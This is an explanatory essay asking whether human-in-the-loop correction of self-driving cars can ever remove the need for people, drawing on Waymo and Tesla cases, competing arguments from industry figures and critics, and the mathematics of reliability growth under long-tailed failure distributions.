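# Does human-in-the-loop correction ever converge to a system that needs no human?

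## The correction loop and what "needing no human" can mean

Human-in-the-loop correction is a way of improving an automated system while it is in use. A person catches or resolves a failure, engineers fix the cause, and the changed system goes back into use. This cycle is the correction loop. Each fix should leave people with a little less to do, but it is an open question whether they will ever have nothing left to do, because traffic, weather and human behaviour keep producing situations that no engineer has seen.

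Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). People still answer the cars' requests for help, collect them when they get stuck and rewrite their software. Whether such a system "needs no human" depends on which of these people count. It also depends on what "converges" means, since the word can stand for at least four different claims.

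### One failure, from catch to fix

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, struck a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and neither car was carrying riders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix*. The second collision shows why engineers think in terms of failure types rather than single accidents. A failure type is a class of situations that the system mishandles for the same reason, so every car running the same software has that weakness until someone fixes it.

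In Phoenix, the collisions revealed the failure. In a test vehicle, a safety driver tries to take control before a collision happens. The vehicle then leaves autonomous mode, which is called a disengagement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) attributes disengagements either to a failure of the technology or to a situation in which the test driver must take over to stay safe. According to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, which drew on an early report by Google (whose self-driving project became Waymo), the car automatically recorded the circumstances leading up to the takeover, and the driver added an account of what had happened.

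When a driver takes over, nobody knows what the car would have done if the driver had waited. Waymo uses simulation to estimate this. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains that the company re-runs the moments after the takeover with the software still driving and models how other road users would have reacted. If the simulated car crashes, analysts judge how severe the crash would have been. The estimate is only as accurate as the model of those reactions, which the paper describes as uncertain.

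The next step is diagnosis. Google's engineers looked for the "underlying issue or family of issues" behind each event. In Phoenix, Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions. How much a repair fixes depends largely on how broadly engineers define the problem. A repair that covers only pickups towed at that angle would leave problems with trailers and other awkward loads unfixed. A repair to motion prediction in general might fix them all, but it could disrupt cases that already worked.

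Engineers next change the software and test it. Google's simulator could produce thousands of variations of a single event, so a fix also had to work in similar cases. Waymo also tests new software against logs of past driving, on closed courses and on public roads. People then make a separate decision about whether to release it. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, describe this as an assessment of the risk that remains in the new deployment. In 2020, the hardest cases went to a board of Waymo executives.

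WardsAuto reported that the Phoenix fix reached the first cars on December 20 and the last on January 12, a wait of nine to 32 days. During such a wait, Waymo's on-call engineers can use the cruder remedy of taking all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. Waymo also consulted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, and filed a voluntary recall of the old software. The correction loop then starts again with the updated cars.

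Software now does part of this work, so a person need not be the one who catches a failure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a program called the Critic that flags poor driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better behaviour for the same events as training data, and the Critic checks the result in simulation before the safety review. By August 2026 the Critic was examining millions of road miles a week and leaving human engineers "the most complex edge cases". It is hard to judge from outside how much human correction this replaces, because Waymo doesn't say in either post what share of failures the Critic finds and what share riders and the public report. Waymo also builds the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from one underlying model, so all three could miss a problem in a situation that the model misinterprets.

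### The people who might leave

At least five human roles surround a self-driving car, and they differ most in how quickly the person has to act.

- The safety driver watches the road and must be able to brake or steer at once.
- The remote assistant helps from a distance when the vehicle cannot work out how to proceed. The vehicle is usually stopped or slow, and an answer can take seconds or minutes.
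- The field crew goes to a vehicle that has broken down, crashed or stuck fast, and moves it.
- The engineer diagnoses failures and changes the system, over days or weeks.
- The person or firm that answers for the outcome deals with police, regulators, courts and the injured, sometimes for years.

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the industry's standard vocabulary from the engineering standards body SAE International, distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. People often confuse the two. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, whereas a remote assistant gives information or advice to the automated system, which continues to do all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object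 is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed.

Waymo's service works in the second way, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Its assistants respond when a car sends a request but do not watch the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice. A specialised team in the United States coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions.

Engineers still have work to do after the safety driver is removed, and they may have more of it. Waymo argues that driving with nobody in the car "reveals novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over." When a safety driver takes over early out of caution, engineers can't see what would have happened next. Waymo has an interest in presenting its driverless miles as better evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

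The last role is different in kind because better software can reduce how often a firm has to answer for a crash, but it cannot take over the duty of answering. Under the SAE vocabulary, acting as the responsible agent towards police and other authorities is one of the ordinary functions of running a driverless fleet. A society could change who carries that responsibility, but only through a legal decision, not by correcting more failures.

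### Levels, operating domains and safe stops

SAE's levels of automation, numbered 0 to 5, concern only the first of these roles. Up to Level 2, a human drives with varying amounts of support. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures without relying on a person to take over, but only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which it is designed to work without a human driver. Level 5 extends this to any road conditions that a typically skilled human could manage.

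Level 4 is possible because of the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that the vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue. It may pull over or, in some cases, stop in its lane. The system therefore only has to handle most situations well and stop safely in the rest.

A developer can reach Level 4 by narrowing the domain instead of correcting more failures. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing unexpected can get onto the track. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do. SAE International states that no complete test could verify a level, and that a Level 4 design remains Level 4 while a test driver is still supervising it. "Level 4" therefore describes an intended division of labour and does not measure how far correction has gone.

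Staying inside the domain is hard without a human driver. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that the driver used to decide when conditions had become too bad, and the automated system must now do this itself. Machine-learning software is poor at detecting important gaps in its training. For example, if its training data included too few people in yellow clothing, it may fail to recognise that a person in yellow is a construction worker directing traffic, or even that they are a person, and it will not detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

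Stopping also causes problems. Koopman and Widen note that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, some involving cars that had immobilised themselves to avoid a crash. No one showed that any of the incidents had harmed a person, but delaying a fire engine is itself a risk. A safe stop may prevent a collision, but it leaves an obstruction that somebody has to clear.

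Suppose a hundred delivery vans cover a million miles a year in one town. Five hundred times a year, a van meets an object that its software cannot classify, and it stops safely every time. Nobody has to act within a second to prevent a crash, so the vans need no driver. But they still need remote assistance, because a stopped van stays in the road until someone identifies the object for it. If engineers halve the number of these stops every year, about sixteen a year will remain after five years. That leaves very little work, but someone must still be on call whenever the vans are running, because a stop could happen at any time.

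### Four things "it converges" can claim

Someone who says that correction converges may be making any of these claims:

1. The failure rate tends to zero. With enough correction, it falls below any positive number one cares to name and stays there.
2. The rate falls below an accepted bar, and the system is then good enough for its purpose.
3. A last failure occurs, after which there are none.
4. Someone can know that one of these things has happened.

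When companies remove a driver, they act on the claim that the rate is below an accepted bar. The rate doesn't have to keep falling, and can level off just under the bar. Choosing the bar is difficult. Car makers commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which depends on what society will accept. Another common bar is a positive risk balance, meaning less harm overall than human drivers would cause. Koopman and Widen consider neither enough alone. They imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths, which many people would reject despite the lower total. They would add constraints on who bears the risk and on breaking traffic law. The same system can therefore meet one bar and fail another.

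A system with a low failure rate can also fail often if it is used enough. In February 2026, Waymo reported that its fleet was driving over four million miles a week. If a given kind of failure happened once every million miles, that fleet would have about four a week, and a fleet ten times larger would have about forty.

The gap between a vanishing rate and a last failure is easier to miss. Take an invented fleet whose chance of a failure in month *n* is 1/*n*, independently of other months. Failure is certain in the first month, has a chance of 1% in month 100 and 0.1% in month 1,000. The rate tends to zero. Now ask how likely the fleet is to get from the end of month *N* to the end of a later month *M* without a failure. Multiply the chances of a clean month:

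*N*/(*N*+1) × (*N*+1)/(*N*+2) × … × (*M*−1)/*M* = *N*/*M*

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. After month 100, the chance of going without a failure until month 200 is one half, until month 1,000 a tenth, and until month 10,000 a hundredth. However large *N* is, the chance shrinks towards zero as *M* grows, so another failure always comes, even though the fleet keeps improving.

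If the chance of failure in month *n* falls faster, as 1/*n*², the fleet will have a last failure with probability one. The same multiplication now gives a chance of *N*/(*N*+1) that no failure ever follows month *N*, which is about 99% after month 100. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, failures eventually stop if the monthly chances add up to a finite total, and never stop if they add up to infinity and the months are independent. Whether failures end therefore depends on how fast their rate falls, which under correction depends on how many rare failure types there are.

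An observer would struggle to tell these two fleets apart. The chance of no failures from month 101 to month 200 is 50% in the first fleet and 99.5% in the second. More than eight years without a failure would therefore only double the odds that the observer was watching the second fleet, whose failures end.

Wu and Santhanam (2020), in *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees*, formalize this difference with two properties. A learner has the first if, with probability one, it makes only finitely many errors. It has the second, stronger property if it can also announce, at any chosen confidence level, that its errors are over. A learner can have the first property without the second, as a guessing game among their examples can show. Someone hides a threshold between 0 and 1. Random points arrive, and the learner guesses which side of the threshold each one falls on, then hears the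 right answer.

If the threshold is a ratio of whole numbers, the learner can list all such ratios and always guess using the first one that fits every answer so far. Each error rules out at least one ratio, and only finitely many come before the true one, so the errors must eventually stop. But the learner can never confirm that they have stopped, because other ratios arbitrarily close to the current guess fit the same answers, and the next point may fall between them and the guess. If the threshold can be any real number, no such list exists, and Wu and Santhanam state that no method can keep the number of errors finite.

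Wu and Santhanam (2021), in *Prediction with Finitely many Errors Almost Surely*, work out exactly when a learner can make the announcement, assuming the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. They leave the full answer open without that assumption. Road traffic violates it because streets, vehicles and the driving software all change while the observations come in.

Removing each human role depends on a different claim in the list. A company can dismiss its safety drivers once it has good evidence that the crash rate is below an accepted bar. It can dismiss its remote assistants when the remaining stops are so few, or so harmless, that leaving them unanswered is acceptable. It can dismiss its engineers for good only if it knows that the last failure worth fixing has already happened, which is the hardest claim to establish.

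## The argument that correction converges and the argument that it stalls

Companies that plan to remove people from driving mostly expect the failure rate to fall below an accepted limit, not to reach zero. Their critics mostly answer that unfamiliar situations never run out. Both could be right, since a system can keep encountering new situations and still fail rarely enough. The two sides disagree about particular premises of the two arguments.

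### The case for convergence

Advocates usually state one or two premises and leave the others implied. In full, the argument needs five:

1. Failures get noticed. With enough vehicles on the road, each kind of failure eventually happens where a person or a program can record it.
2. Fixes hold. A failure that engineers have corrected does not come back.
3. Fixes cover similar cases. Correcting one event also corrects others that share its cause.
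4. The supply of new failure types runs down. Engineers remove them faster than changes in traffic or software add them.
5. What remains is tolerable. The failures still left are so rare or so mild that society accepts them with nobody standing by.

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving, with nobody watching the road, needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity" (CleanTechnica, *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?*, 2026). Musk therefore accepts that rare situations are very numerous, but he assumes that a finite amount of driving can cover enough of them.

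Tesla's customers supply those miles by supervising cars that drive themselves. According to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), the fleet passed Musk's threshold in spring 2026 and was adding about 29 million miles a day, twice the January rate. At that pace, a failure that happens once in a billion miles occurs about every five weeks. But Tesla did not then let customers stop supervising, and Musk had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough. A mileage total measures exposure, the amount of driving in which failures could have appeared, but not how many of them drivers noticed or how many of the fixes held.

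Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third. Karpathy said that "every single nine is the same amount of work" and guessed that his team had got through two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, three more nines, which would cut the failure rate a thousandfold, would take five to seven and a half years.

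If Karpathy's rule holds, enough work can bring the failure rate below any threshold, but failures may never stop entirely. When failures become ten times rarer, a developer has to drive ten times as far to find the same number of them. The rule is one engineer's impression, and the next tenfold reduction could take far more work than the last if the remaining failures have many separate causes. Karpathy thinks the problem is tractable but "not even near done".

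Several developers now hope for broader fixes. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, describes tools for finding rare failures and training specifically against them. In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (2026), Kannan, of the driverless-car company Motional, expects models that combine vision, language and action to give cars "more common-sense intuition". Olson, another industry executive, made a similar case to Tech Brew (2026), saying that a person with six hours of driver's education can already reason through a strange situation without having trained for it. All of them have a commercial stake in the answer. When Patel suggested that modern models already have such common sense, Karpathy doubted that they generalize so well "completely out of the box".

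Mobileye also explains why extra miles alone may be a slow remedy. *Driving the long tail* ranks situations by how common they are and gives the *i*-th a probability proportional to *i*^(−β), where β is greater than 1. It then derives a learning exponent of (β − 1)/2β, which is 0.1 when β is 1.25. If a model's error falls in inverse proportion to the 0.1 power of its training data, halving the error takes about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as much data. This result favours choosing the most informative cases over relying on mileage, although a model's error is not a crash rate.

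Waymo has treated some human help as a precaution that it can reduce with experience. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, its cars encountered thousands of dark traffic lights. The cars can treat these as four-way stops, but some sent requests for a person to confirm this, and the requests piled up. Stationary cars blocked intersections. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and was "refining them to match our current scale".

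An advocate of convergence would say the human task disappeared because the cars no longer needed it, while Brooks thinks the company removed a safety check because it had too few people to carry it out. Choosing between these readings would require knowing how often the person had overruled the car, and the passage Brooks quotes doesn't include that figure.

### The case for a stall

The opposing argument also has five premises:

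1. Unfamiliar situations never run out, because ordinary things combine in new ways and the world keeps changing.
2. Each such situation is too rare to appear in the training data, but together they carry too much risk to ignore.
3. Fixes are narrow or unreliable, so removing one failure can leave close relatives behind.
4. Learned software copes badly with the unfamiliar, so a person has to step in.
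5. Success enlarges the task. When a system masters one job, people give it a harder one.

If these hold, some people stay, though perhaps out of sight.

Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, put the argument in statistical terms in a 2018 paper, "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling". In a heavy-tailed distribution, very many types of event are each very rare but together carry too much of the risk to ignore. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, the post that introduced the paper, Koopman warned that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat "drive/fail/fix" development, his name for a simple correction loop. In his 2018 slides, he compares two hypothetical systems that have the same failure rate, but only one improves much when engineers fix every failure they see.

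Testing a fix can also give false confidence. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, which holds that a system debugged until it passes its tests is free only of the bugs those tests can find. The system may still fail in a situation that differs very slightly from the tested one.

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (July 2026) goes further, arguing that edge cases, meaning anything scarce or missing in the training data, are for practical purposes infinite. Many contain only familiar elements, but the right behaviour depends on how those elements fit together. If a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on, but if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should stay until the worker turns it round.

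Koopman adds that retraining may fail even when engineers know the problem, citing Waymo's trouble with school buses. He speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving, because engineers may struggle to find the data that would correct a bad behavior. He is firmer about remote assistance, which he says proves that the industry has "already admitted defeat" on handling every rare event autonomously. Even if the supply of edge cases is endless, he thinks the question is whether developers can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. His answer is "Perhaps", and he thinks that point is easily a decade away, if it comes at all.

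The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus blames the learning method. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, written in August 2023 after a driverless car got stuck in concrete, he said that however much data these systems train on, "there's always something new." His reason, given in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, is that neural networks generalize well near their training examples and badly far from them. In his view, a car needs a general rule against running into big things, so that it can avoid an overturned trailer without having seen one at that particular angle.

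Marcus traces this weakness to his experiments in the 1990s on networks with three layers, which are weak evidence about the much larger models in today's cars. He also concedes that rain and snow had become less of a problem since he first raised them in 2016, so correction had worked on conditions engineers knew about. His argument does not rule out success with a different technology, since he calls for new methods.

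Brooks objects that the people have only moved elsewhere. Besides remote staff, he describes gig workers who earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, which a taxi driver would do without anyone counting it as driving. Karpathy similarly told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, though he admitted that he did not know the details of Waymo's operation. Brooks also says that a service with remote helpers falls short of Level 4, but SAE International's vocabulary does not support this, because it separates remote advice from driving. He is still right that the more often cars need help, the less a company saves by removing the driver.

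Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015) described a moving frontier between what machines can and cannot solve. For *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri drew on more than 200 interviews and a five-year study of people who do small online tasks for software companies. One such task arises when an Uber driver shaves off his beard and the app can no longer match his selfie to his photo on file. A worker, perhaps in India, compares the two pictures before the ride can go ahead. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in every 100 US pickups needs such a check, or roughly 13,000 a day.

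They observe that workers train software to take over particular tasks and then move on to new ones, and they conclude that the wish to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans". Their evidence shows that this has happened repeatedly, not that it always will, and elsewhere they say only that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever end. Even if new tasks always appear, any one fixed task could still become fully automatic.

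### What happened to the forecasts

Forecasts offer a rough check on both arguments. Brooks keeps a list of twenty forecasts that major executives had made by 2017, and Tesla has since made more. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports the company's latest date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars. In the newest forecast, on December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders that he was 99% confident unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

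| Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen executive forecasts from 2017 or earlier, due by the end of 2025 | None met by January 2026 | Brooks |
| Brooks, 2018: no taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" by January 2025, with remote helpers | Brooks |
| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Both opened | Brooks |
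| Waymo: five more US cities in 2026, making ten | Driverless in ten cities by spring 2026 | Brooks; Electrek |
| Musk, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | By November, he spoke of doubling a fleet that had started at 30 | Brooks |
| Tesla: unsupervised driving in customers' cars by the end of 2025 | Missed; moved to late 2026, then to the second quarter of 2027 and only inside Robotaxi zones | Electrek; Lambert |
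| Musk, December 2026: unsupervised driving everywhere on Earth in 2027 | Not yet due | Ehsan |

Waymo kept its promises about named cities, where it could choose the streets and prepare for them. Tesla missed its dates for making customers' cars drive themselves, and its current plan is much narrower than its original promise of a car that drives its owner anywhere. This fits the idea that correction works faster in a limited operating domain, although the two companies also differ in sensors, strategy and caution.

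The missed dates are strong evidence against confident forecasts of general autonomy, but they don't show whether progress is slow or has stalled. A developer would miss the deadline whether the system needed two more nines of reliability than expected or could never reach the required level. Brooks, a sceptic, also misjudged the speed of progress.

### Where the two sides disagree

Musk and Koopman both describe a long tail of rare situations, but they differ over whether a developer can get far enough through it. The number of possible situations may be infinite while the number of failure types is small. For example, a car that recognises only the trailer positions it has seen has a separate weakness for each new position, while a car that avoids any large object has none of these weaknesses. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a fix also covers similar cases. If it does,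 Koopman's endless edge cases need not require endless repairs.

Electrek argues that even the best human drivers have not met every possible situation, but they can handle a wide range of new ones safely. Koopman agrees that human drivers "muddle through", and he credits common sense, which he thinks machine learning lacks. Developers could settle the separate dispute over whether fixes last by publishing how often corrected failures return.

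The two sides also define convergence differently. For Musk, it means that nobody has to supervise the car from inside it. His forecast still allows for remote human helpers. At the December meeting he spoke of remotely recovering stuck vehicles, a function he called too dangerous to "give everyone on the internet". For Karpathy, convergence means self-driving at such a scale that people no longer need licences. Under both definitions, the failure rate falls below an accepted level.

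Marcus mainly denies that there will be a last failure, and adds that current methods will not meet an acceptable standard everywhere. Brooks wants the remote and field workers gone too, or at least needed so rarely that the service makes money. Gray and Suri ask about human work across a whole economy, which could grow even as individual systems needed fewer people. Koopman would accept a low enough failure rate with remote assistants, provided they made the service safe. He and Musk contradict each other on when cars could handle rare situations without that help, but only if Musk's "everywhere on Earth" excludes remote assistants. Otherwise, both could be right.

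## How fast the failure rate falls when every failure is fixed

Part of the dispute between Koopman and Musk over the long tail is arithmetic, because engineers who learn from failures on the road can fix only the ones that have happened. To isolate this part, this section assumes ideal correction, meaning that somebody notices every failure, engineers fix its cause at once, and that type of failure never returns. Real fixes sometimes fail or create new faults, so actual progress will usually be slower. Under ideal correction, the failure rate can fall quickly or extremely slowly, depending on how many types of failure a system has and how rare they are.

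### The residual failure rate

Suppose failure type *i* occurs on average λᵢ times per mile, at random and independently of the other types. The chance that it has not appeared in the first *t* miles is e^(−λᵢ*t*). A type that occurs on average once every million miles therefore has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first million miles and a 5% chance of not appearing in the first three million.

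Only hidden types can cause failures in future, since engineers have fixed the rest. The expected contribution of each type is its own rate multiplied by the chance that it is still hidden. Adding these up gives the residual failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile from types that nobody has fixed yet:

*R*(*t*) = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢ*t*)

This looks useless for prediction, because nobody knows the rates of failures that have not happened. In 1996, Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found a way round the problem. A common failure type has probably appeared already, and a very rare one adds little even if it is still hidden. The worst case lies in between. The derivative of λe^(−λ*t*) with respect to λ is zero when λ = 1/*t*, where the contribution is 1/(e·*t*). No single type can contribute more than that, so for a system with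 *N* types:

*R*(*t*) ≤ *N*/(e·*t*)

With 100 failure types, for example, the residual rate after a billion miles is at most one failure per 27 million miles, however common or rare each type is. The actual rate reaches this bound only if every type occurs once per billion miles on average. If the types' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high.

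Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with several sets of failure records. In one experiment, three programs written for the same task had 31 distinct faults between them, and most of the intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. One interval was far shorter, because an earlier correction had introduced a new fault. For a generation of telephone switches, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the minimum the bound allowed. It dropped after long use, apparently because newly installed switches ran parts of the software that earlier ones had not. The method also requires an estimate of *N*, and for the switches Bishop and Bloomfield added 50% to the number of known faults.

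### Koopman's two systems

The bound depends on the number of failure types. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows how much that number matters by comparing two hypothetical systems that both begin with one dangerous surprise every million miles. Each then drives a billion test miles. That is slightly more than the 941 million miles that all of New York's medallion taxis together drive in a year, according to *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016).

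The first system has 100 failure types, each occurring on average once every 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, a type would occur ten times on average if nobody fixed it, so the chance that it never appears is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The expected failure rate falls by the same factor, from one failure per million miles to one in about 22 billion. This rate is an average over a 99.5% chance that engineers have found all 100 types and no failures remain, and a small chance that they have missed one, which will occur about once every 100 million miles.

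The second system has 100,000 failure types, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles reveals only about 1% of them. Engineers fix roughly 1,000 failures, ten times as many as in the first system, but the average distance between failures grows only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound doesn't help at this stage because it allows 37 failures per million miles, and the system never averaged more than one.

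Under ideal correction, what Koopman calls a ceiling is a delay, because the second system has a finite list of failure types and each fix shortens it. After 100 billion miles, it would fail once every 2.7 million miles. After a trillion, it would fail once every 22 billion miles, the same rate the first system reached with a thousandth of the driving. New York's taxis would take more than 1,000 years to drive a trillion miles. All American drivers together would take about four months, since RAND, the research organisation, puts their total at nearly 3 trillion miles a year.

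If the same total risk is divided among more types of failure, each fix removes less of it. Only the extreme case puts a true ceiling on reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield note that with infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would leave the failure rate unchanged. For a company, though, a thousand-year delay is as bad as a ceiling, and traffic would change in that time anyway.

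### How rare real software faults are

Koopman gave every failure type the same rate to keep the example simple. In real software the rates differ widely, as the IBM researcher E. N. Adams showed in 1984 with years of data on the company's products. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises his results. In stable released products, the most troublesome faults caused a failure about every 18 months and the rarest less than once in 5,000 years. More than half the faults caused failures less than once in 1,500 years, so fixing over 60% of all the faults could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), apparently citing the same data, adds that about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

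So the number of bugs fixed is a poor measure of progress. Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults, which tended to show up early. The formula for *R*(*t*) predicts this, because faults that cause frequent failures are likely to be found first.

Rare faults still matter. A fault that appears once in 1,500 years on one computer would appear about every eight weeks somewhere among 10,000 computers. Once engineers have fixed the frequent faults, the rare ones account for nearly all of the remaining risk.

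### Infinitely many failure types

If Koopman is right that edge cases are practically infinite, and they do not reduce to a small number of failure types, then *N* is infinite and the bound *N*/(e·*t*) places no limit on the residual failure rate. The rate can still fall, at a speed that depends on how quickly the failure types become rarer when ranked from most to least common.

Rank the types from most to least common, and suppose that the *i*-th occurs at a rate of

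λᵢ = *c* · *i*^(−1/α)

where *c* is the rate of the most common type. The tail exponent α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how heavy the tail is. When α is 0.5, the tenth type is a hundred times rarer than the first. When α is 0.8, it is only about 18 times rarer, so much more of the risk lies far down the list.

After *t* miles, most types with rates well above 1/*t* have appeared and most with rates well below 1/*t* have not. The boundary is at the rank *m* where *c* · *m*^(−1/α) = 1/*t*, which gives *m* = (*ct*)^α. The number of types that engineers have fixed therefore grows in proportion to *t*^α. The remaining risk is roughly the sum of all the rates beyond rank *m*, which is proportional to *c* · *m*^(1−1/α). Substituting for *m* gives

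*R*(*t*) ∝ *t*^(−(1−α))

An exact calculation changes only the constant factor. To cut the failure rate tenfold, a developer must multiply the total miles driven by 10^(1/(1−α)). By then, the developer will have fixed 10^(α/(1−α)) times as many failure types.

| Tail exponent α | Total miles for a tenfold cut in the failure rate | Total fixes for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 times as many | 1.8 times as many |
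| 0.5 | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.8 | 100,000 times as many | 10,000 times as many |

If a system with α = 0.5 starts with one failure every 1,000 miles, then after a million miles engineers will have fixed about 43 failure types, and failures will occur about every 46,000 miles. After 100 million miles, engineers will have fixed about 440 types, and failures will occur about every 460,000 miles.

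The last column bears on Karpathy's remark that every extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. If work means the number of fixes, his rule holds when α is close to 0, which means that each tenfold band of rarity contains about the same number of failure types. Each nine then requires ten times as much driving as the one before, but no more fixes. At α = 0.5, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before, so a team that reached its first three nines at a steady pace would soon fall behind that pace.

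IBM's data do not rule out a heavy tail. In a product with 10,000 faults and α = 0.8, the rarest 60% would account for only about 2.5% of the initial failure rate, which is consistent with Adams's figure. Rare faults that make up a small share of the initial risk can still take an enormous amount of driving to remove.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* claims that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement". This claim is too strong under ideal correction, where the failure rate tends to zero for every α below 1. It is a reasonable practical warning for α = 0.8, but much less so for α = 0.2.

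New failures never end, even though the rate tends to zero. The list of failure types is infinite, and each type has some chance of occurring on every mile, so each will eventually occur. Ideal correction lets each type cause exactly one failure, so the total number of failures over all time equals the number of types, and failures eventually stop if and only if that number is finite. The invented fleet whose monthly chance of failure fell as 1/*n*² could have only a finite number of failure types.

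A power law is only one possible shape for the tail. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite earlier evidence that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve, and they propose a reason why the structure of programs would produce one. With a finite number of faults distributed this way, the failure rate would at first fall much as it does with a heavy power-law tail, but after engineers had found about half of the faults, it would fall faster than 1/*t*. In the early stages, a developer could easily mistake this curve for the much less hopeful power-law curve.

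### What engineers have measured

Engineers noticed the same kind of curve long before anyone applied it to self-driving cars. In 1964, J. T. Duane studied tests of complex aircraft accessories in which engineers fixed faults as they went along. When he plotted total failures against total test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points fell close to a straight line. The US National Academies described this history in a 2015 review of how the Department of Defense models reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as engineers find and remove faults.

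Ten years later, Larry Crow turned Duane's line into a statistical model that became the standard one in US defence work. It gives the failure rate after a test time *T* as

λ(*T*) = μβ*T*^(β−1)

where μ sets the scale and β determines how fast reliability grows. This is the power-law result again, with β in place of α. When β is 0.5, for instance, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes a hundred times as much testing. If β is 1 the rate never changes, and if β is above 1 it gets worse.

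Littlewood and Strigini give figures from testing a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew 11.7-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.65-fold, from 289 to 1,054. A tail exponent of 0.5 would predict that both the number of failures and the time between them grew about 3.4-fold, which is close to the actual 3.25-fold growth in failures and the estimated 3.65-fold growth in time. This is only one program, and the times to the next failure came from a statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen such diminishing returns.

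An endless power-law tail of rare faults is one possible explanation for these curves, but the curves don't prove it. ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* notes that no underlying theory lets anyone predict the model's parameters in advance. Other explanations are also possible. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, takes 56 failures that Crow had used as an example and models them as early failures that die out, followed by a constant failure rate. The rate would then level off instead of falling forever, as it does in Crow's model.

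A Duane plot makes the two hard to tell apart because it uses all the failures since testing began. Early failures stay in the total after engineers have fixed them, so even if failures stopped completely, the average since the start would fall only in proportion to 1/*T*. Under the power law, the current failure rate is α times that average, so a fleet with α = 0.5 is now failing half as often as its lifetime average. To see whether progress has stalled, an analyst has to look at recent failures separately.

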